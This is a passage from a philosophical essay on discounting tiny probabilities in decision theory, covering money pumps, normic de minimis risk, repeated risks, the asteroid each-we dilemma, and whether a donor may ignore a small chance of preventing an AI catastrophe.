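But someone now has to choose what to compare the options with, and that choice can change which option is better. In an example of Kosonen's, a person with $2,000 can take a sure dollar or a gamble that loses $1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise wins $10. If the person applies stochastic discounting to gains and losses, with a threshold of 0.02, the possible loss is negligible, and the gamble is worth 0.99 × 10 = $9.90, which beats the sure dollar. If they apply it to total wealth, every result is above zero, so only unusually high levels can be ignored. The gamble is then worth 1,000 + 0.99 × 1,010 = $1,999.90, and the sure dollar, at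 $2,001, is better.

Kosonen thinks the baseline version better captures the motive for discounting, since it doesn't start counting remote chances of huge losses just because a person is well off. But she notes that it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance, because it leaves out uncertainty about everything the choice does not affect. The version based on totals has the opposite fault of counting things the choice does not affect. If it includes past value, learning that history went better than we thought could oblige us to stop ignoring a tiny risk today.

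### Mixing a gamble with a sure thing

Tail discounting conflicts with Independence, the principle that if X is better than Y, mixing each with the same chance of Z keeps X better. Kosonen's example uses three prospects:

- A gives nothing for certain.
- B gives an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000.
- C gives $1 for certain.

A is clearly better than B, and tail discounting also ranks A above B. Now suppose each is mixed with C to form a new gamble. The first gives A with probability 0.02, the second gives B with probability 0.02, and both otherwise give C.

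| Probability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixed with C | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| B mixed with C | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |

With a threshold of 0.01, tail discounting ignores the second mixture's entire chance of losing a million, leaving a certain $1. The first mixture keeps a 0.01 chance of nothing, so it is worth 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about $0.99. Tail discounting therefore prefers the second mixture, which contains B, however large the loss. Stochastic discounting with a threshold of 0.02 gives the same ranking, valuing the second mixture at $0.99 and the first at $0.98.

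Mixing thus has much the same effect as splitting an outcome. B's loss has probability 1/2 when a person considers B alone, but 1/100 when B is part of a larger gamble. Under tail discounting, the verdict no longer depends on how finely we describe a prospect, but it still depends on how much of a person's situation the prospect includes.

The reversal makes the person vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades in which following their own preferences leaves them with a sure loss. In Kosonen's version, which comes from Johan Gustafsson, the person starts with the mixture containing B. For half a cent, a trader offers to swap it for an otherwise identical mixture that allows no later trades. If the person refuses and the 2% event then occurs, the trader will offer to replace B with A for free.

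The person reasons backwards from the second trade. If the event occurred, they would accept A, so refusing the first trade means holding the mixture with A, worth about $0.99. Accepting it means holding the mixture with B minus half a cent, worth $0.995, so they pay the half cent. But they could have kept the original mixture by refusing both trades, and it is half a cent better in every state. They have also paid to give up the chance to escape a gamble they would want to escape if the event occurred.

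The baseline version avoids this only from some starting points. If the mixture with B is the baseline, switching to the mixture with A gives a 0.01 chance of being a million dollars better off and a 0.01 chance of being a dollar worse off. At a threshold of 0.02 both chances are negligible, so the options tie, and ordinary expected utility favours the mixture with A. Someone who is offered the mixture with B but doesn't already hold it still prefers it to the mixture with A.

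Another reply is resolute choice, the policy of adopting the best plan at the outset and keeping to it unless something unexpected happens. A resolute person plans to refuse both trades and loses nothing to the trader. But if the 2% event occurs, they must turn down a sure $0 in favour of an even chance of losing a million dollars. A defender can say that keeping to a plan sometimes requires acts that would look foolish on their own. Kosonen answers that no reasonable plan could include this act, especially as the loss could be arbitrarily large and B could make it almost certain.

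Kosonen also points out that the preference is troubling even without a trader. If given the chance, the person would commit to B over A before learning whether the event has occurred. They would be refusing free information to bind themselves to a terrible gamble. As she acknowledges, a defender might reply that calling this commitment irrational just assumes that the ranking of the mixtures is wrong. That reply is consistent, but it requires accepting that a loss of any size can become irrelevant once it is part of a large enough gamble.

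### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel argues that discounting leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not avoid the dilemma. This argument applies to tail discounting too. In its basic form, tail discounting scores each prospect separately, so it cannot produce circular preferences and gives fanatical verdicts instead. It ignores small probabilities only at the best and worst ends of a prospect, so Pascal's tiny chance of heaven gets its full weight if it falls anywhere else.

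One could instead compare options two at a time, list the differences between them from worst to best, and ignore the extreme differences. Kosonen mentions this pairwise version, and it lets Pascal refuse the mugger whatever his other prospects are. But it can rank options in a circle. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the first ticket pays that number in dollars. The second ticket pays a dollar more than the first on every draw except 100, when it pays only $1. The third pays a dollar more than the second on every draw except 99, when it pays only $1, and so on.

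With a threshold of 1%, each ticket is better than the one before, because it pays a dollar more with probability 0.99 and the 1% chance of a $99 drop is ignored. After 100 exchanges the person is back at the first ticket. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a trader can exploit such preferences by charging for a trade that returns a person to where they began. Here the person would pay 50 cents for each exchange and end up with the original ticket and $50 less.

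Cibinel concludes that unless someone finds a general framework for discounting, we must either accept fanaticism despite its problems or question whether a normative theory of decision is viable. Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes towards extreme risks and excludes only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

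### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* proposes that a person may instead ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would call for a special explanation if they occurred. (The answer to the Pasadena game discussed earlier is from a different Smith, Nicholas J. J. Smith.) For example, a 20-minute bus ride that takes an hour calls for an explanation, such as a breakdown or a diversion, but an opponent drawing a better hand at poker does not, however unlikely the hand was.

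Smith gives each possibility a rank of abnormality relative to the person's evidence, starting from 0 for the most normal. The person may ignore outcomes whose rank is above a threshold, then weigh the rest by their ordinary probabilities. Smith also leaves open that they may ignore nothing and maximise expected utility as usual. The key rule concerns combinations:

abnormality of (X or Y) = the lower of the abnormality of X and the abnormality of Y.

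"X or Y" needs no more explanation than whichever of X and Y is more normal, since either would make it true. So if an outcome is normal enough to count, at least one of its parts must count too, and splitting the outcome can't make all of it negligible.

Smith's example is a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall. One in 10,000 similar houses contains asbestos, which is blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. Under naive discounting with a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the homeowner counts the possibility of asbestos but ignores blue asbestos and brown asbestos, which each have a probability of 1 in 20,000. On Smith's theory, if asbestos is normal enough to count and the two colours are equally normal, both colours count.

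Splitting can still change a verdict, because one part of an outcome may be more abnormal than the whole. Suppose a driver has a 4.99% chance of being late because of traffic, which costs 1 unit of utility, and a 0.01% chance of being late because of a serious crash, which costs 10,000. If we treat lateness as a single outcome, it is as normal as traffic, so it counts, with an expected cost of about 1.05 units. If we separate the crash and it is abnormal enough to ignore, the expected cost falls to about 0.05. As with tail discounting, these changes eventually stop. Smith proves that every description can be refined to a point where no further splitting changes the value of any option.

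The theory ignores different risks than any probability threshold would. Smith wants to allow a drive to the pharmacy, despite the small risk of killing someone, but not a lottery that kills an innocent person if one marked ticket is drawn, however many tickets there are. A death on the drive would need a special explanation. Drawing the marked ticket would be as normal as drawing any other, and some ticket must be drawn, so that outcome has rank 0. The theory therefore does not fully avoid fanaticism. Pascal may ignore the mugger, because the mugger's honesty would need a lot of explanation. But if the devil settles his offers by a fair lottery, every result counts, and a person whose utility is proportional to years of life should make all 50,000 trades.

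Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raise three objections, which Martin Smith answers in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. One is that the theory permits dominated choices. If two acts differ only in an abnormal state, a person who ignores that state may choose the act that does worse in it. Smith is willing to accept this, but he also offers the same remedy as tail discounting, breaking ties by ordinary expected utility. This works when the person applies the test to states, because they then ignore the same states for every act.

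Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that people could ignore risks that are cheap to deal with, such as treatable diseases. Smith replies that abnormality depends on evidence. Lyme disease needs less explanation after a tick bite, and someone with no bite and no symptoms may reasonably ignore the possibility when booking a trip. The reply is persuasive about the trip but less so about a test that costs a penny. The theory permits taking the test, since a person may always maximise expected utility, but it also permits skipping it.

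Their remaining objection is that some risks are too severe to ignore, such as high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. Smith answers that knowing the average level is low does not make a high level abnormal, although a clear test result might. He denies that severity alone should make a possibility count. Choosing one grocery shop over another might very slightly raise the chance of hitting a diplomat's car and so starting a nuclear war, and he thinks a shopper may ignore that possibility.

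Smith himself raises a harder case, which he leaves open. Twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, and it will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so any failure would be abnormal. The rule for combinations makes "at least one fails" just as abnormal as a single failure, so a person thinking of moving in might be allowed to ignore the risk of collapse. Yet if each support independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A stricter threshold would make the collapse count, but Smith admits that adopting one just for this case looks ad hoc. He adds that naive discounting does no better, because we can divide the collapse into many different ways it could happen, each of them improbable. Tail discounting with a threshold of 1% counts the collapse, because it adds up the probabilities of those ways before applying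 the threshold.

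## What counts as one choice: repeated risks, groups and existential risk

Tail discounting adds up risks before applying the threshold, but only within a single choice. When someone takes the same small risk every day, each day's choice is a new prospect, and the threshold applies to each one separately.

Suppose a person uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and every morning they can have a small pleasure that carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing them. They ignore the risk and accept. If they do so every day for 40 years, or 14,610 times, the chance that it kills them is

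1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁴⁶¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

If they had to accept or refuse all 40 years at once, they would count this risk and surely refuse. Tail discounting leads to the same two verdicts, as long as other outcomes that bad are rare enough for each day's risk to fall within the ignored tail.

This is the individuation problem applied to choices instead of outcomes. Whether a risk counts depends on its probability within one choice, and a large risk can be spread over many choices. Splitting the devil's ten years into a hundred lives changed only how the offer was described, but here the person may really make a new decision each morning, so the division is harder to dismiss as just a different description.

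Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem about choices over time in *Probabilities cannot be rationally neglected* (2016). Nicholas J. J. Smith, who defended discounting in the Pasadena game, replied the same year, and Monton gave a similar reply in 2019. According to Kosonen, both hold that a person must evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and must not ignore a risk if its total probability across those choices is above the threshold. The person in the example must then give each day's 1 in 20,000 risk its full weight. If they have 40 years left to live, each day's risk is an expected loss of about 18 hours of life, so the pleasure must be worth at least that much to justify taking it.

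Kosonen notes that this reply assumes rational people can commit themselves to future choices. Someone who can't controls only today's 1 in 20,000 chance, and so has little reason to consider the total. She adds that the reply doesn't help against the money pump described earlier.

### Seat belts

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use road safety to argue that acting on tiny probabilities is not absurd. The chance of dying is about one in a million for every 500 miles by car or 35 miles by bicycle, yet nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that the risk per trip is the wrong quantity, because 500 miles can also be divided into 500 one-mile drives, each with a risk of 1 in 500 million. A driver who evaluates each drive separately may never put on a belt.

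At that rate, a driver passes Monton's threshold after 0.4 millimetres, Condorcet's after about 3,500 miles and Buffon's after 50,000 miles. The essay therefore looks at the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, which it puts at about 1 in 100. That is higher than the rate per mile implies, since a person would have to drive five million miles to reach it. But even 500,000 miles brings a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is above all three thresholds.

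It is unclear which miles to include. If only future miles count, a driver with Buffon's threshold should wear a belt until they have just under 50,000 miles left to drive, and then stop wearing it for good. If past miles count too, the driver should keep wearing it, but the reason is risks they have already survived. The essay accepts that wearing a belt may well be fanatical for someone who will drive only one mile in their life.

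It is harder to say what makes two choices relevantly similar. A reader of the essay asks about people who both drive and cycle. At the rates above, 1,000 miles by car carries a risk of 2 in a million, and 200 miles by bicycle a risk of 5.7 in a million. Condorcet's threshold is about 6.9 in a million. A person who treats driving and cycling as separate series can ignore both risks, but if they form one series, the total is 7.7 in a million and both count. The reader adds that one could just as well divide driving into main roads and side roads, so that a risk previously above the threshold falls below it.

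The author suggests grouping all decisions that might kill a person, since a death in a car is about as bad as a death on a bicycle. This again groups decisions by value, so slight differences in value cause the same trouble as before. Dying at 40 is usually a little worse than dying at 41, so a strict version would split the series by date.

A whole life is a less arbitrary unit. A person could choose one policy for every decision they will ever face and apply the threshold to the policy as a whole. But they could then ignore very few recurring risks, so they would behave much as if they had chosen a far lower threshold. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people think about the larger series to which a moral decision belongs, all but the most risk-averse would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. If Zhao is right, grouping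 choices is a reason to give up discounting small probabilities.

Another reader defends wearing seat belts without grouping risks together. Someone who talks themselves out of a belt today can use the same reasoning tomorrow, so today's choice makes a long series of unbelted trips more likely. The reader thinks this reason doesn't extend to humanity's survival, because a typical individual has hardly any influence on what others do. If that is right, a person can ignore small probabilities, wear a belt, and still disregard their tiny effect on a global catastrophe. The author replies that a driver who ignored small probabilities and whose decisions didn't affect one another would still never wear a belt, which also seems wrong. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) also doubts that the cases can be separated so easily. He finds it difficult to identify a view that undermines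 mainstream efforts to protect the far future without also undermining seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

### The asteroid case

Kosonen extends the problem from one person's choices to the choices of many people. In the example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, but enough of them together would very probably succeed. Each attempt has a small cost.

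To put numbers on this, let there be 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and let every operator use Buffon's threshold. If all of them launch, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

State discounting ignores improbable states. An operator who applies it distinguishes three states: the asteroid hits the Earth whether or not the operator launches, it misses whether or not the operator launches, or the operator's launch determines whether it hits. The probability that the launch is decisive is 1 in 20,000 if nobody else launches and about 1 in 3 million if everybody else does, so the operator ignores that state in either case. In the other two states, launching has a cost but no benefit, so nobody launches and the asteroid hits.

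An expected utility maximiser would multiply even the 1 in 3 million by about eight billion lives, get some 2,700 lives, and launch. Philosophers often justify voting in the same way, because one vote is very unlikely to decide an election but would affect millions of people if it did. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities has to give up that justification.

Rules that ignore improbable outcomes instead of improbable states face a variant of this problem. Many asteroids are approaching, each unlikely to hit, and each operator's system can target only one. If all the operators follow such a rule, each ignores the asteroid they could have stopped, although at least one asteroid will probably hit.

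Derek Parfit called such cases each-we dilemmas. If each person does better by a theory's standards, together they do worse by the same standards. The operators here all want the same thing and accept the same theory, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the problem arises because people pursue different aims.

### Asking what the group can do

Kosonen argues that people who discount can avoid these dilemmas only by accepting a principle she calls collective difference-making. They must ask whether everyone's choices together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. The operators together have a 99.3% chance, so none of them may ignore their own small chance. One way to apply the principle is to choose a threshold low enough that the dilemmas don't arise. Another is to extend Smith's and Monton's reply, so that each person reasons as if they faced everyone's choices in sequence.

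The principle does not automatically bring back Pascal's mugger, because small chances add up only if they are sufficiently independent. However many people pay the same mugger, the chance that any of them gets the reward stays tiny, because it always depends on whether he has magical powers. If the offers came from different muggers whose honesty was independent, about five offers at 1 in 10 quadrillion each would reach Monton's threshold.

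Kosonen considers several answers to why the group's chances should matter to what one member ought to do. One is that groups may have their own reasons to make things better, and that these give each member a reason to do their part. Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, if the outcome is still open and may depend on whether enough people act. Her account suits voting better than the asteroid case, where a single hit is enough, and Kosonen is unsure whether Nefsky would apply it to the asteroid. Rule consequentialists, who follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences, would presumably launch.

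Evidential decision theory offers another answer, because it ranks acts by the results a person should expect given that they choose them, whether or not the acts cause those results. An operator's decision to launch may then count in favour of launching, because it is evidence that similar operators will launch too. If the others are not similar enough, the decision is no longer evidence of what they will do, and the dilemma returns. Someone who judges each act only by its own effects can't use any of these answers, because no single operator has an option that gives a 99.3% chance of saving the Earth.

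The principle also requires a decision about who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether it includes small children, animals, AI systems and intelligent aliens. Any boundary, such as including only those engaged in a joint project, allows new dilemmas with those outside it. In her example, an asteroid approaches each of many planets, and each planet has one weak defence system. If the people on each planet ignore the other planets when deciding whether to use their system, nobody uses one and every planet is lost, although at least one would probably have survived if all had used theirs.

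Without a boundary, what a person should do can depend on what agents in distant galaxies face. An operator should launch if enough others have the same choice, but not if no one else does. This violates separability, the principle that distant events one cannot affect should not change which nearby prospect is better. Beckstead and Thomas argue that rejecting fanaticism can make remote events relevant to what is best even without the group principle.

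Evaluating acts as a group can also hide differences between them. Mintz-Woo (2016), in *A New Defence of Probability Discounting*, makes this point about driving and carbon emissions. (His "probability discounting" means weighting outcomes by their probability, as expected utility theory does.) If we look only at a practice as a whole, we can't tell whether each act adds an infinitesimal risk or a substantial one. Someone who ignores small probabilities can avoid this problem by using the group's total risk only to decide whether a risk counts, and then weighing each act by its own probability.

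### One donor and an AI catastrophe

Longtermism is the view that the value of our most important acts depends mainly on their effects on the far future. Kosonen (2023) gives the usual argument for it in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. So many people might exist in the future that even a tiny chance of affecting how it goes outweighs an act's near-term effects. One objection is that a single person's chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, is small enough to ignore. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* and considers it the strongest of the three objections she discusses.

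Her 2022 thesis describes a donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 to give. At a little over $4,000 per life, the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, would save about 2.5 lives with it. The alternative is research on AI safety. Following Greaves and MacAskill, Kosonen assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next 100 years, and assumes that $1 billion would reduce that chance by at least a hundredth:

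- $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.
- $10,000 is 1/100,000 of that sum, and reduces the risk by 1 in 10 billion.

Without discounting, AI safety is the better choice if the expected number of future people is above 25 billion, because 25 billion × 10⁻¹⁰ = 2.5 lives. Kosonen calculates about 12 trillion if humanity lasts another 87,000 years on Earth, which would make the donation worth 1,200 lives. But if Shivani ignores the state in which her donation decides whether the catastrophe happens, the donation is worth nothing, and she should buy bed nets.

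Whether she may ignore that state, and whether the group principle changes the answer, depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Donor's chance: 1 in 10 billion | Group's chance: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Ignored | Ignored |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Ignored | Counts |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts |

The verdicts for the donor and the group differ only under Condorcet's threshold. Under Monton's, Shivani's donation counts on its own, and at Kosonen's rate even five cents would count. Monton's threshold matters more for asteroid detection, where Kosonen estimates that $10,000 would reduce the risk by about 1 in 33,000 trillion. Shivani would ignore that reduction, but the full $1.2 billion programme would reduce the risk by about 1 in 300 billion, which is large enough to count.

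These results depend on the assumed risk, which Kosonen chose to be conservative. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at 1 in 10. With that figure and the same spending, the group's chance rises to 1 in 1,000 and Shivani's to 1 in 100 million, so Buffon's threshold also falls between them. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the 2025 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper still gives a conservative estimate that $1 billion would reduce the risk by about 1 in 100,000.

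The No Difference Argument also depends on how Shivani divides up the states. She combines all the ways her donation could prevent an AI catastrophe into one state, though the catastrophes would differ in how and when they happened and how much was lost. Kosonen considers this arbitrary. If Shivani divides states by value instead, she might ignore even a large influence, because it consists of many different cases that are each improbable. The group's 1 in 100,000 probability would also be split into smaller ones, so the objection and the reply on behalf of the group both depend on combining the states.

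### Could a defender accept the collective failure?

Kosonen concludes that longtermism survives the objection whether or not the group principle is right. If the principle is right, Shivani may not ignore her chance of preventing a catastrophe, because the donors' combined chance is not negligible. If it is wrong, discounting small probabilities lets the asteroid hit. That makes discounting implausible, and the objection depends on discounting.

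The table shows a gap in the first half of this argument. Someone with Buffon's threshold can accept the group principle and launch at the asteroid, because the operators together have a 99.3% chance of success, but still ignore AI safety, because $1 billion buys only a 1 in 100,000 chance. Kosonen could reply that the relevant group is larger. At the same rate, $10 billion would reach Buffon's threshold. But then Shivani's verdict depends on how much of other people's spending she includes, and the group principle doesn't determine that amount.

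*Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats a $10 donation as part of humanity's whole effort against existential risk, and so as not negligible. Yet it rejects funding an obscure researcher whose work reduces the risk by 1 in 10²⁰, because that reduction is small enough to ignore. Funding the researcher could equally be counted as part of humanity's effort. The paper tentatively defines the relevant group as everyone taking the same action, but this doesn't settle which group a donor belongs to, because "funding AI safety" and "funding this researcher" both describe what the donor does.

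The second half of Kosonen's argument assumes that a defender can't accept the collective failure. A reader of the essay tests this with eight billion people, who each ignore probabilities below a threshold just above one in a million. Each chooses between a trivial inconvenience and a one in a million chance of an awful experience. They all take the chance, and about 8,000 people suffer, which everyone agrees is worse than eight billion trivial inconveniences. The author is inclined to say that everyone acted rationally and the 8,000 were unlucky. In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021), Kosonen herself treats a mismatch between discounting for individuals and for a population as a reason to reject the principle that whatever is better for each person in prospect is better overall.

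The failure is easier to accept when people are gambling with their own welfare. The author is much more inclined to add the risks up when each person could accept the inconvenience to spare somebody else the risk. The reader finds it strange to treat the two cases differently, but Shivani's case is of the second kind, since most of the people she might save are not yet born.

A defender could still say that a theory of choice guides individuals, and that no operator controls what the others do. This is consistent, and Kosonen claims only that the failure makes state discounting significantly less plausible. The defender can add that expected utility theory may also lead a whole population to ruin. If eight billion people whose utility is proportional to years of life each made all 50,000 of the devil's trades, with independent chances, almost certainly none would survive the night. But those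 people would endorse the same trades if they evaluated them as a group, whereas the operators would not endorse their own inaction, because by their own theory the 100,000 launches, taken as one choice, were worth making.
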